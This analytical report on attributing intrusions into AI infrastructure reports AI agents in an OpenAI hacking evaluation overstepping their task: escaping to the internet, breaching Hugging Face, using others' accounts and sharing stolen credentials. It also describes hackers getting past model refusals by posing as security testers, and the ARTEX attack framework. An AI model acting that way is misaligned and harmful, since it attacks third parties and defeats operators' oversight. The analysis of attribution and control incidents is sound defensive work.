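OpenAI learned partly by luck that agents active in its own systems were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. It dates the break-in to 11–13 July in the technical report it published in August. On 17 July, after reading the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems, but nobody yet connected it to the break-in. The next day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files in an outside storage account that the agents had been using. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two because its intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies matched the cases within a day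 of sharing their findings.

Other accounts differ slightly on the dates. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts OpenAI's first contact on 16 July, based on a talk the company gave at a security conference. The written report's date of 17 July is the better one, because the report is later and more detailed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later technical account by Hugging Face that counts about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. That span probably includes the agents' preparations on an outside machine before they entered the production systems on 11 July.

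The agents left a misleading trail, though nobody had told them to frame anyone. They worked through a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and stored material in the account of a user at another firm, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. An investigator who traced the activity only to the last machine would have suspected the Modal customer or the user at Organization 1.

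The tools were also a poor guide to who was responsible. Agents in separate test runs shared credentials and techniques on an improvised message board. On 19 July, agents built on a third model used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind to regain control of an OpenAI server. Comparing tools, the usual method of attribution, would make all of this look like the work of one disciplined team.

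### If the victim had been a state laboratory

Suppose the victim had been a government weapons laboratory, the agents had belonged to a leading AI company in a rival state, and the two states had been in a crisis.

The laboratory's investigators would have seen an intruder that exploited previously unknown flaws and went from a single foothold to administrative control of several clusters in under 13 hours. It had also encrypted some of what it took and used other people's accounts to hide its activity. Until recently, few organisations outside the intelligence services could have done all this, so the investigators would probably have suspected a state. The apparent decoys would have strengthened that suspicion because they suggested an intent to deceive. But OpenAI also records various failed attempts, and some of what looked like deception may have been trial and error.

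If the investigators had then recognised the name of the company's server, they would have correctly identified both the machine and its operator. This would have made officials more likely to mistake the accident for a deliberate intrusion, because they would have had good evidence that a company with ties to the rival government had broken into a weapons laboratory, and no evidence that it was an accident. A patient analyst might have noticed that the intruder kept looking for the answers to a hacking test, which would be odd for a spy, but analysts have little time for such careful work in a crisis.

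Eavesdropping on the rival might not have helped. Nobody at OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face breach until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, so a foreign service listening to its managers that week would have heard no mention of a link. It could have taken the silence as a sign of innocence or of good security.

Hugging Face learned who was responsible because it had made the breach public, an unrelated alarm went off at OpenAI, and OpenAI's staff then contacted Hugging Face. A weapons laboratory would probably have kept its breach secret, and a company in a hostile country would have been very unlikely to contact the laboratory and ask it to change its passwords. The US-China incident channel of September 2026 could in principle carry such a message, but only after the company had discovered what its agents had done.

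Even access to OpenAI's internal records might not have shown whether the company had tolerated the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed on or around 26 May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of a server, and they took the server offline. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

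OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood the agents' communications. This is plausible, since people in a large organisation often have separate pieces of information that nobody puts together. But a hostile government reading the same records could reasonably conclude that the company knew its agents were breaking out and carried on.

Outside reviewers have not tested OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June, so others mostly have to take the company's word for it. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

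### Control incidents

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of AI because of an executive order on official language, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

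National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The two can overlap, as in the July breach, which was a control incident at OpenAI and an ordinary security incident at Hugging Face.

An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore exclude actions caused by prompt injection, in which an outsider hides commands in material the agent reads, or by a backdoor planted in the model. In both cases they treat the agent as having followed instructions from someone other than its operator.

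Investigators normally reason from the machine to the person at the keyboard, from that person to an employer, and from the employer to the orders it must have given. This works because people employed to break into foreign laboratories rarely choose their own targets. An AI agent may choose its own. When OpenAI gave its agents a hacking exercise, they chose to target Hugging Face. Proof that a company's agents carried out an intrusion is therefore weak evidence that the company wanted it, and even weaker evidence that its government did. Investigators have to ask whether the company ordered, tolerated or did not know of the intrusion before they ask the same about the state.

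The category also gives a guilty government a new excuse. A government caught spying could claim that an agent had exceeded its task, and the victim could hardly disprove this without the operator's records of the agent's instructions and reasoning. The October guidance asks operators to preserve models and test environments as far as an investigation requires, and to share information on control incidents with NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A US company might accept that, but proving to a rival government that a model had misbehaved would mean handing over the same records and exposing an unreleased model.

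Prompt injection could also serve as a false flag. If a third state used hidden commands to turn a rival's agent against someone else, the victim would trace the intrusion to real machines and a real operator, and would find no forged code. The victim could discover the trick only by closely examining what the agent had seen. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises a sponsored article about the guidance by an expert at the security company BeyondTrust. The expert says that responders in the middle of an incident usually do not know an agent's intent. They have an account, its permissions and a list of actions, which may look the same whether or not somebody gave the order. BeyondTrust sells tools for managing accounts, but the observation holds regardless.

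A single test rarely produces a control incident. The same article cites a laboratory that disclosed six in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. But developers run so many tests that the total is no longer small. An executive at another security firm, Mitiga, writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026. Based on his own tally, he says the number is probably above 80 and that about half reached an outside party. He complains that NIST's guidance addresses the laboratories but neglects the organisations their agents break into.

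Some operators took months to notice or confirm what had happened. Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach of the country's Medicare portal. If a government had denied during those months that its companies were involved, the denial would have been false even though the government believed it.

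### Tools that many groups share

Investigators have long identified hackers by their tools. This works best when each group writes its own, but ARTEX is available to anyone. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 as a program for organisations to test their own defences. Its AI agents look for weaknesses, exploit them and copy out data with little human help.

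The FBI warned on 13 November that a variety of hackers had been using ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, since at least August. The FBI's examples, reported in iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, include both espionage and theft. Microsoft attributed one campaign to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with China. CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese espionage group, which it calls Vapor Panda, had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries. South Korean police arrested seven members of a gang that had stolen about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX. An investigator therefore cannot tell from traces of ARTEX alone even whether the intruder was a spy or a thief.

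ARTEX contains no AI model of its own, so each user connects it to one. The FBI found that users most often chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The bureau said users chose them because they are capable and cheap, and do not refuse when the user describes the work as a security test. Criminals in any country would have the same reasons to choose them. Hugging Face's investigators used GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, after the safeguards on commercial models blocked their requests for help.

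Billing records for the AI model can also mislead. Amazon's security staff watched ARTEX agents steal keys to other people's AI accounts and use those accounts to pay for the search for more keys. The model's provider would have seen an innocent customer's name on the account.

The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October and denied any part in the attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that modified copies and a commercial version are still circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. Investigators might eventually be able to recognise some groups again by the modified versions they use, but a rival could copy those versions too.

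According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA said on 30 November that such frameworks change the speed and scale of hackers' work but not their techniques. This helps defenders more than it helps attribution, since many groups can now run the same techniques through the same program, and an agent that runs around the clock does not reveal when its owner works. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) notes that the frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed. Investigators may therefore collect plenty of evidence about the machines but learn less than before about who used them.

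The South Korean arrests show that police can trace a shared tool to named suspects, but they need other evidence, such as payments, servers or mistakes by the suspects.

Some of the victims in late 2026 were US government agencies. On 4 December the New York Times, citing US officials, reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using ARTEX to breach several agencies' systems, including sensitive networks that the FBI and the CIA use. The officials did not make their evidence public. The Straits Times reported that CISA and the FBI declined to comment and that the Chinese embassy called such accusations disinformation. The tool came from a Chinese engineer, but that is almost no evidence that hackers tied to China were responsible, given who else uses it.

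Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that it also remained unclear how far the breaches went, or whether they differed from the opportunistic probing of earlier campaigns. Someone who uses ARTEX against thousands of organisations may breach an intelligence agency without having chosen it as a target. President Trump nevertheless assumed Beijing was responsible, saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us."

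### Companies that accuse states

Governments used to largely control when an accusation against another state became public. AI companies now make such accusations themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks and government agencies. The hackers told the model they were security testers. As many as four of the intrusions succeeded.

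Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state "with high confidence". It based this judgement on the digital infrastructure the hackers used and on other clues, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the attribution "unfounded speculation", and independent agencies had not confirmed it when Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had identified the group as Chinese-backed.

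Anthropic had evidence that a victim would lack, because it could see how the hackers directed its model. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, described people approving the next step or asking Claude whether it was sure of a result. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but those exchanges show that people were in charge, so this was not a control incident. To work out who employed those people, Anthropic needed the infrastructure and clues it did not publish, and outsiders cannot judge how strong those clues were.

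OpenAI's announcement of July 2026 is easier to believe than a company's accusation against a foreign state, because OpenAI was blaming itself and Hugging Face held matching evidence. A company that accuses a foreign state may be just as honest, but it has a reputation to protect and does not have to manage the diplomatic consequences. Its government then comes under pressure to endorse the accusation or explain why it will not, possibly before the government's own analysts have finished their work.

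These accusations often leave the government's role unclear. In November 2026 Amazon assessed with moderate confidence that the ARTEX activity it had recorded came from several "China-nexus" groups. That term can cover an intelligence officer, a contractor or a criminal the authorities tolerate, so officials reading such a report still have to find out whether Beijing ordered the activity.

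## Working out what the intrusion was for

Even if investigators establish that a rival's intelligence service was inside the training cluster, the victim's government still has to work out why. It can look at which system the intruders entered, what tools they left behind, when they came, and how relations between the two countries stood at the time.

Asking the rival is unlikely to settle what the intrusion was for. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* explains that an intruder who admits to being in a network helps the victim remove them. Even a sincere promise to do no damage would be hard to believe, since the intruder could later use the same access for another purpose.

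### Clues in the intrusion itself

Buchanan and Cunningham regard the choice of target as a hint about the intruder's purpose. Intruders in the industrial control systems of critical infrastructure, for example, are more likely to be preparing an attack than collecting intelligence. The nearest equivalent in AI infrastructure is the equipment that controls a data centre's power and cooling, which holds little that a spy would want. An intrusion into the software that controls the cluster is more ambiguous. That software assigns jobs to chips and can stop them, which a saboteur would find useful, but it also shows what the rival is training and how far it has got.

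An intruder's tools take longer to interpret. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), the nuclear security expert James Acton warns that leaders may have to decide before analysts have finished studying a piece of malicious software. Even if the analysts establish that it can only copy files, the intruder could follow it with a destructive program until the victim finds and repairs the weakness that let it in. Lohn suggests that a captured AI agent might reveal its purpose more readily than today's hacking tools do, but adds that this would be reassuring only if the agent were hard to replace with a more aggressive one.

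An analyst could take either careless or careful concealment as a sign that an intrusion was meant for sabotage. Buchanan and Cunningham suggest that if an intrusion is easy to discover, the intruder may have planned to use it at once and not bothered to hide it. But a Chinese military text they quote says that preparing an attack requires far more secrecy than spying does.

An intrusion that began during or just before a crisis may be an attempt to influence the crisis, but it may also be spying, since that is when a government most wants to know what its rival is planning. Small test attacks would be better evidence of sabotage than timing. A burst of messages between the intruder and the program they left behind may precede an attack, though routine spying can also produce such bursts.

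The timing of an intrusion may become a better clue to its purpose as AI improves. Lohn argues that if AI makes attacks faster to prepare, states will have less need to hide in a network long before they want to damage it, while spies will still benefit from staying. An intruder who had been present for years would then be more likely to be a spy, and a break-in at the height of a crisis would be more alarming than it is today.

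### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on what the government believed beforehand. Suppose investigators find that the intruders have persistent access to the cluster's control software, meaning they can get back in after a restart or a password change. The probability of finding such access is 0.8 if the rival is preparing sabotage and 0.4 if it is only spying.

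In a calm year, the government's analysts think there is a 5 per cent chance that an intrusion by this rival is preparation for sabotage. This starting estimate is the prior. Bayes' rule combines it with the evidence to give a new estimate, the posterior:

(0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.04 ÷ 0.42, or about 9.5 per cent

Out of 1,000 such intrusions, 50 would be preparation for sabotage, and 40 of those would show persistent access. The other 950 would be spying, and 380 of those would also show persistent access. So 40 of the 420 intrusions with persistent access would be preparation for sabotage.

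Now suppose that investigators make the same discovery during a crisis, when the analysts start from a prior of 30 per cent:

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.52, or about 46 per cent

The intruders did the same thing in both cases. The government thinks sabotage is unlikely in one and almost as likely as not in the other only because its prior estimates of the probability of sabotage were different.

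The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing it under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. For persistent access, the ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.4, or 2. Spies need lasting access too, so finding it does little to distinguish the two explanations. The ratio is higher for evidence that a spy would be very unlikely to leave, as the two further invented examples in the table show.

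| Evidence | Probability if preparing sabotage | Probability if only spying | Likelihood ratio | Posterior in a calm year (prior 5%) | Posterior in a crisis (prior 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent access to the control software | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 9.5% | 46% |
| A dormant program that can only corrupt checkpoints | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 72% | 96% |
| Months of copying research code, with permission to alter it but no attempt to do so | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1.7% | 12.5% |

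Finding a dormant program would persuade even a government that had little suspicion at first that the intruder planned sabotage. Evidence that the intruder had spent months copying data would reassure a suspicious government, though a saboteur waiting for orders might do the same. Investigators therefore learn more by looking for evidence of the intruder's purpose than by confirming again that the intruder could have done damage.

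Analysts can also make weak evidence look strong by counting it several times. Hidden software, an administrator's password and a second way into the network may each seem suspicious, but an intruder who wants persistent access will usually try to get all three. If analysts treated these as independent clues, each with a ratio of 2, their estimate in the crisis would be 77 per cent.

It is debatable whether analysts who find an intrusion during a crisis should judge its purpose from a prior based on the crisis. If the logs show that the intruders got in two years earlier, the rival did not send them because of the crisis. The analysts should then start from the prior for when the intruders got in, because a tense week is weak evidence about a decision made two years before. They should ask separately whether the purpose has changed since, as it may have.

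The example also assumes that somebody chose to break in. If the intruder might have been an AI agent that exceeded its task, as in the Hugging Face breach, the analysts need a third explanation with its own probability.

### What each side knows about the other's hackers

A government bases its initial assumption about an intrusion's purpose partly on how the rival organises its hackers and what its military textbooks teach them. Buchanan and Cunningham compared US and Chinese documents to learn how each country might interpret an intrusion by the other. They present their findings as tentative because the Chinese sources were older and scarcer than the US ones, and because China did not officially admit to having an offensive hacking force.

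One department of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) was thought to handle most hacking for espionage, and another most hacking for attack. Reforms in 2015 and 2016 combined them in the Strategic Support Force, whose network warfare part became the PLA Cyberspace Force in April 2024, according to Small Wars Journal. Before the merger, tracing an intrusion to the espionage department would have been some evidence of spying, but tracing one to the combined force reveals much less about its purpose. Chinese investigators faced a similar problem when Buchanan and Cunningham wrote, because one general led both the NSA, which spies, and US Cyber Command, which also attacks.

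The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a book from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, describes the principles of cyber surveillance and cyber attack as essentially identical, and says that pressing a key may be enough to turn one into the other. An American official who has read this has a reason to treat Chinese spying as a possible first step towards an attack. Yet the book also says that cyber reconnaissance is unlikely to cause a crisis or war, and does not explain how the victim is supposed to distinguish it from an attack.

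Buchanan and Cunningham found no Chinese military text that discussed the danger of a victim mistaking espionage for preparation for an attack. They infer that China is more likely to misread American intrusions and to overlook how its own may appear. They acknowledge that Chinese strategists may instead have considered the risk and think it small. Liu Yangyue, a scholar at China's National University of Defense Technology, argued from data on past incidents that states do not always assume the worst when they come under cyber attack. He worried more about misattribution.

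American officials had considered the risk in detail. A secret directive that President Obama signed in 2012 required the president's approval for any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences, even one meant only to collect intelligence. In 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with a policy that gave commanders more freedom. Cyber Command was confident that its more aggressive approach would not provoke serious retaliation. Buchanan and Cunningham doubt that past restraint justifies this confidence. China may have held back because it was militarily weaker, and that weakness was disappearing.

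Buchanan and Cunningham wrote in 2020 that China had never officially blamed another state for a cyber attack. In September 2022, however, a Chinese government agency accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University (TRT World, *Did the US hack China's aeronautics, space research university?*, 2022). *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian also named a purpose, describing an alleged NSA operation against China's National Time Service Center as pre-positioning for possible large-scale destruction. The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, and Lin was answering a US accusation about Chinese hackers, so his statement may not reflect what Chinese analysts privately believe. But it shows that Chinese officials now publicly interpret American intrusions in the way Buchanan and Cunningham feared.

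Proposals from outside government may raise suspicion too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which sets out the MAIM thesis, notes that the unpredictability of training gives saboteurs cover. It also urges states to clarify a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage and moves through covert to overt sabotage. A shared ladder would help governments discuss their limits in advance, but it would be less useful to a government that has just discovered hidden access, because the intruder could be engaged in either espionage or covert sabotage.

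### Intrusions into nuclear command systems

Acton examines intrusions into the networks that states use to watch for a nuclear attack and to control their own nuclear forces, where a misreading could do the most harm. Nuclear-armed rivals have a defensive reason to spy on each other's networks, since each wants to know if the other is preparing to launch.

A state that discovers spying in its networks may be alarmed even if it is certain the intruder has damaged nothing. For example, information about the location of mobile missiles would help an enemy destroy them. Satellites can gather similar information, but a state usually cannot tell whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite. When it finds an intruder in its network, it knows that some of its defences have failed.

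The state may also mistake the spying for an attack on the network. Acton compares hacking with drone surveillance. A government that only wanted to watch a rival's nuclear forces would have an obvious reason not to use armed drones, but a hacker has no equally visible way to show that an intrusion is only for spying.

He also argues that a state could reach the wrong conclusion without finding an intruder. A sophisticated attack might leave no trace, so a lack of evidence may not reassure a state that believes its rival is capable of one. If a command system then fails because of a bad design or an old component, officials may blame hackers. The operators have a motive to encourage that explanation if they would otherwise be held responsible.

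The consequences of an intrusion depend on what the target state fears. China and Russia worry that the United States could destroy or disable their nuclear forces, so they might see American spying as preparation for that. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive, but it might interpret interference with its early-warning system as the prelude to a nuclear attack. Acton thinks hackers could at best delay the use of a nuclear arsenal, and that the danger comes from what the target believes.

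Experts disagree about those beliefs. Three Russian specialists, including a former general of the country's missile forces, wrote that Russia's nuclear command systems were isolated and probably not vulnerable to hackers. At about the same time, the Russian scholar Sergey Rogov called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats.

### Clusters with civilian and military users

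Some of Acton's reasoning applies to a cluster that serves both companies and armed forces. He notes that malware aimed at a conventional military network could accidentally spread to nuclear systems, particularly where the two share equipment. Similarly, a spy who wanted a company's research could break into software that also managed military jobs, and the government would have good reason to worry about those jobs whatever the spy had come for.

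The spy might not know that the military jobs existed. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that the same data centres support both military and civilian work. It finds no public information showing whether the three Amazon data centres in the Gulf struck by drones on 1 March 2026 were contributing to military operations. An intelligence service has better sources than the public, but it may still misjudge who is using a foreign data centre in a given month.

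Acton's warning about faults applies even more to large AI training clusters. They break down many times a day, so a nervous government would have far more failures to blame on hackers than it would with a nuclear command system.

The pressure to use a weapon before losing it applies less to AI infrastructure. A government that expects to lose its missiles may consider launching them first, but it cannot use a half-trained model this way. If a saboteur destroys a month of training, the government loses that month and the money spent on computing. The comparison with missiles is closer for a model-serving system that commanders depend on during a crisis. The US military has already used AI in combat operations against Iran, according to The Washington Times (2026). Even so, a military can keep backups and move work to other sites if it has prepared to do so.

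Officials' beliefs about AI could weaken this distinction. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* suggests that a lead of several months in AI could bring a massive strategic advantage, and predicts that states' red lines will depend on how integral AI is to their military capabilities. A government that believed its next model would decide the balance of power might fear damage to a training job almost as much as damage to a weapon. That belief could be dangerous even if it was wrong, as with beliefs about nuclear forces.

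Intruders may also enter a cluster to steal commercial secrets. Many companies would like a rival's research methods or model weights, while few would pay for the secrets of a nuclear command network. Investigators should therefore assign a lower prior to sabotage at an AI company than at such a network. *AI Sovereignty* points out that, because AI has both civilian and military uses, a state may attack it to hurt a rival's economy or a particular industry. So even if investigators correctly conclude that an intrusion was sabotage, they may be wrong to infer that the state behind it is preparing for war.

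The layout of the infrastructure also affects how easily a state can tell what an intrusion was for. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that the risk of inadvertent nuclear use is highest where a few large hubs process information for both nuclear and conventional forces. A big shared cluster also concentrates different users' work in one place, although it may have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Governments can reduce the ambiguity by keeping their work on separate infrastructure. According to the trade publication VKTR, Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government clients alone.

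If military jobs ran only on such sites, an intrusion into a commercial cluster would be easier to dismiss as industrial espionage, but one into a government site would be harder to explain away. Separation also lets a deliberate attacker be more certain of what they are hitting, as the same paper warns about nuclear networks.

Recent events may lead governments to assume that an intrusion is preparation for an attack, even at a commercial site. After the Gulf strikes, Iran declared eighteen technology companies legitimate military targets, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. A company on that list has reason to suspect that Iranian hackers in its network are choosing targets. But Iran made the threat during a war, so it reveals little about what Chinese or Russian hackers want in peacetime.

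### Biases towards alarm

Robert Jervis, whose work on the security dilemma Buchanan drew on, also argued that leaders tend to fit new information to what they already believe, and to see more planning in a rival's behaviour than there is. In the worked example, an analyst convinced that the rival is hostile might decide that a mere spy would not have gone to so much trouble, and lower the probability of finding persistent access if the purpose was spying from 0.4 to 0.2. The estimate in the crisis then rises from 46 to 63 per cent, because the analyst has counted the crisis twice, once in the prior and again in judging the evidence.

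Buchanan and Cunningham expect that in a real crisis, a rival's actions that helped cause the crisis will seem to confirm its bad intentions, and that leaders may even take the discovery of an intrusion as a sign that a conventional attack is coming. They also cite the political scientist Rose McDermott, who argues that surprise makes people more likely to judge an event deliberate. Fear and anger may have opposite effects on the decision to respond, since fear tends to make people cautious and anger makes them more willing to take risks.

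The people who make the final judgement may know the least about hacking. A specialist who finds intruders every month may regard another one as routine, while a minister or general hearing of an intrusion for the first time may be horrified. In a crisis, the specialists may not be present, and senior officials then rely on comparisons with things they know better, which can mislead them. Robert Work, a US deputy defence secretary, for example, once described fairly minor operations against the Islamic State as dropping "cyberbombs".

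Worst-case planning is sensible, but it becomes dangerous when officials report its assumptions as findings. Even if the chance of sabotage is only 9.5 per cent, a company should search its checkpoints for changes and prepare to work without the cluster, because these precautions are a small burden compared with losing the model. But a leader who reads that the security staff are "treating the intrusion as sabotage" may not realise that they think it is probably espionage.

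### The case for assuming espionage

Governments have long lived with foreign spies. In *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack*, Brown (2015) writes that states generally tolerate espionage as part of international relations, though he thought the internet might be changing this. Martin Libicki, a scholar of cyber conflict, told The CyberWire that people often confuse cyber espionage with cyber attack. He considers cyber espionage a legitimate state activity, with a few caveats, but not cyber attack. On this view, an experienced intelligence service that finds an intruder should assume it has caught a spy unless it has evidence of something worse.

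The record gives some support to this assumption. A Cato Institute study of cyber operations between 2000 and 2016 found few aggressive attacks meant to have a decisive effect. AI companies are also obvious targets for spies. In June 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike judged that groups linked to China had posed the greatest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *„NYT”: Hakerzy powiązani z Chinami użyli AI w atakach na systemy USA*. In September 2026 US officials accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, which they described as theft, and China called the accusation groundless, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'* (2026).

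Buchanan and Cunningham consider whether the United States and China have come to accept preparation for attack as normal practice. Each country may expect to lose some networks in a war and plan to fight without them. If so, even an intruder preparing sabotage might cause little alarm. Buchanan and Cunningham are reluctant to rely on this, because they found little evidence that China shares the American confidence that such risks are manageable.

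Espionage is also easier to tolerate in principle than to recognise. In 2011, American talking points for a NATO intelligence meeting (available in The Intercept's *NATO Civilian Intelligence Council*, 2015) clearly distinguished cyber espionage from cyber attack, but pre-positioning fits neither category.

Experience can mislead a service too, because it learns only from the intrusions it detects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival carries out 100 intrusions, 90 to spy and 10 to prepare sabotage. The victim detects 60 per cent of the spying, because it involves moving large amounts of data, but only 20 per cent of the quieter preparation for sabotage. It will therefore find 54 cases of spying and two of preparation, and its analysts will conclude that about one intrusion in 28 is dangerous. That is correct for the intrusions they have found, but eight of the 44 still hidden,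 or almost one in five, are preparation for sabotage.

Buchanan and Cunningham expect states to search their networks harder when tension rises, and so to find intruders who have been there for years. Leaders who receive five such reports in a week may think the rival has begun a new campaign. Before accepting this, they should ask when each intruder first got in, which the company's logs may show if they go back far enough.

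## How governments have classified and answered intrusions

Once a government has formed a view of what the intruders wanted, it must decide what to call the intrusion. The legal category limits how it may respond, and the rival can judge from officials' public wording how seriously they take the intrusion. US officials have described three deep intrusions of recent years as intelligence gathering, espionage and preparation for attack, but their responses differed less than those labels suggest.

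### Espionage, sovereignty and force in international law

International law does not ban peacetime espionage as such. No general treaty forbids it, and most states punish the spies they catch while running spies of their own. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial study by legal experts of how international law applies to hacking, reaches the same conclusion about cyber espionage but adds that a spy's methods can still be unlawful. An intelligence service that shuts down a hospital's computers while copying patient records is responsible for the shutdown, even if it only wanted the records.

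States disagree about whether a break-in that causes no damage is unlawful. The dispute is about sovereignty, a state's authority over what happens on its own territory. Jeremy Wright, then the UK's attorney general, said in 2018 that sovereignty does not create a separate legal rule against hacking. In 2020 Paul Ney, general counsel of the US Department of Defense, saw too little consistent state practice to conclude that international law generally forbids such break-ins. France had taken nearly the opposite position in 2019, when it said that a foreign state's cyberattack on French digital systems breaches French sovereignty. The African Union's common position of 2024 sets no minimum level of harm, so unauthorised access by a foreign state is enough to violate sovereignty, while Germany does not count negligible effects as a violation.

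The UN Charter prohibits the use of force, and most governments decide whether a cyber operation counts as force mainly by asking whether its effects would count if bombs or soldiers had caused them. In 2012 Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, gave the example of hackers who open a dam above a populated area. Whether economic harm can count is less settled. The Netherlands said in 2019 that it could not rule out treating an operation with very serious financial or economic effects as force.

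A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack. The International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, whereas the United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. If an intrusion is unlawful but falls short of force, the victim may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as disabling the servers the hackers use. Countermeasures must be proportionate and intended to make the other state comply with the law. If the intrusion is lawful but unwelcome, the victim may take only lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats, imposing sanctions or prosecuting the hackers.

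Pre-positioning has no legal category of its own. A dormant program has not yet had any effects, so it looks like espionage to a lawyer who classifies intrusions by their effects. States such as the United States and the UK that claim a right to defend themselves before an attack still require the attack to be imminent. Access to a system shows that an attack is possible, but not that it is imminent.

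### Three hypothetical cases

If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a company's newest model and does nothing else, the theft is espionage, and the model's value does not make it a use of force. A political commitment may still apply. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for the commercial benefit of companies, and the G20 leaders adopted a similar commitment that November. Whether the theft breaks such a commitment depends on its purpose. The commitment rules out stealing the weights for a national AI company but not for a military laboratory, and a state could easily give them to both.

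In another case, saboteurs introduce errors into a training run, and after two months the company has to abandon the model. Nobody is hurt and the chips still work. The Tallinn experts could not agree whether altering data breaches sovereignty if it causes neither physical damage nor a loss of function, and a spoiled model is close to the kind of case they disagreed about.

The victim state could also call the corruption unlawful intervention, which means coercing a state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Coercion would be hard to show if the target were a private company that did not know anyone was interfering. A claim that the corruption amounted to force would be weaker still, because even a loss of $200 million would be small for a national economy.

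Finally, suppose hackers switch off a data centre's cooling. Many states could reasonably call this a use of force if equipment burns or someone dies, but few would if the machines shut themselves down safely and staff restart them the next day. The classification also depends on the site's customers, because an outage that disables a hospital's systems may kill patients many miles away, while one that stops a training job causes a delay.

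The strikes on data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 were much easier to classify, because they were physical attacks during a war. In CyberScoop's *Why data centers now belong on the critical infrastructure list*, Grant Geyer of the security firm Claroty contrasts the strikes with earlier state campaigns against data centres, which were intrusions for espionage or pre-positioning.

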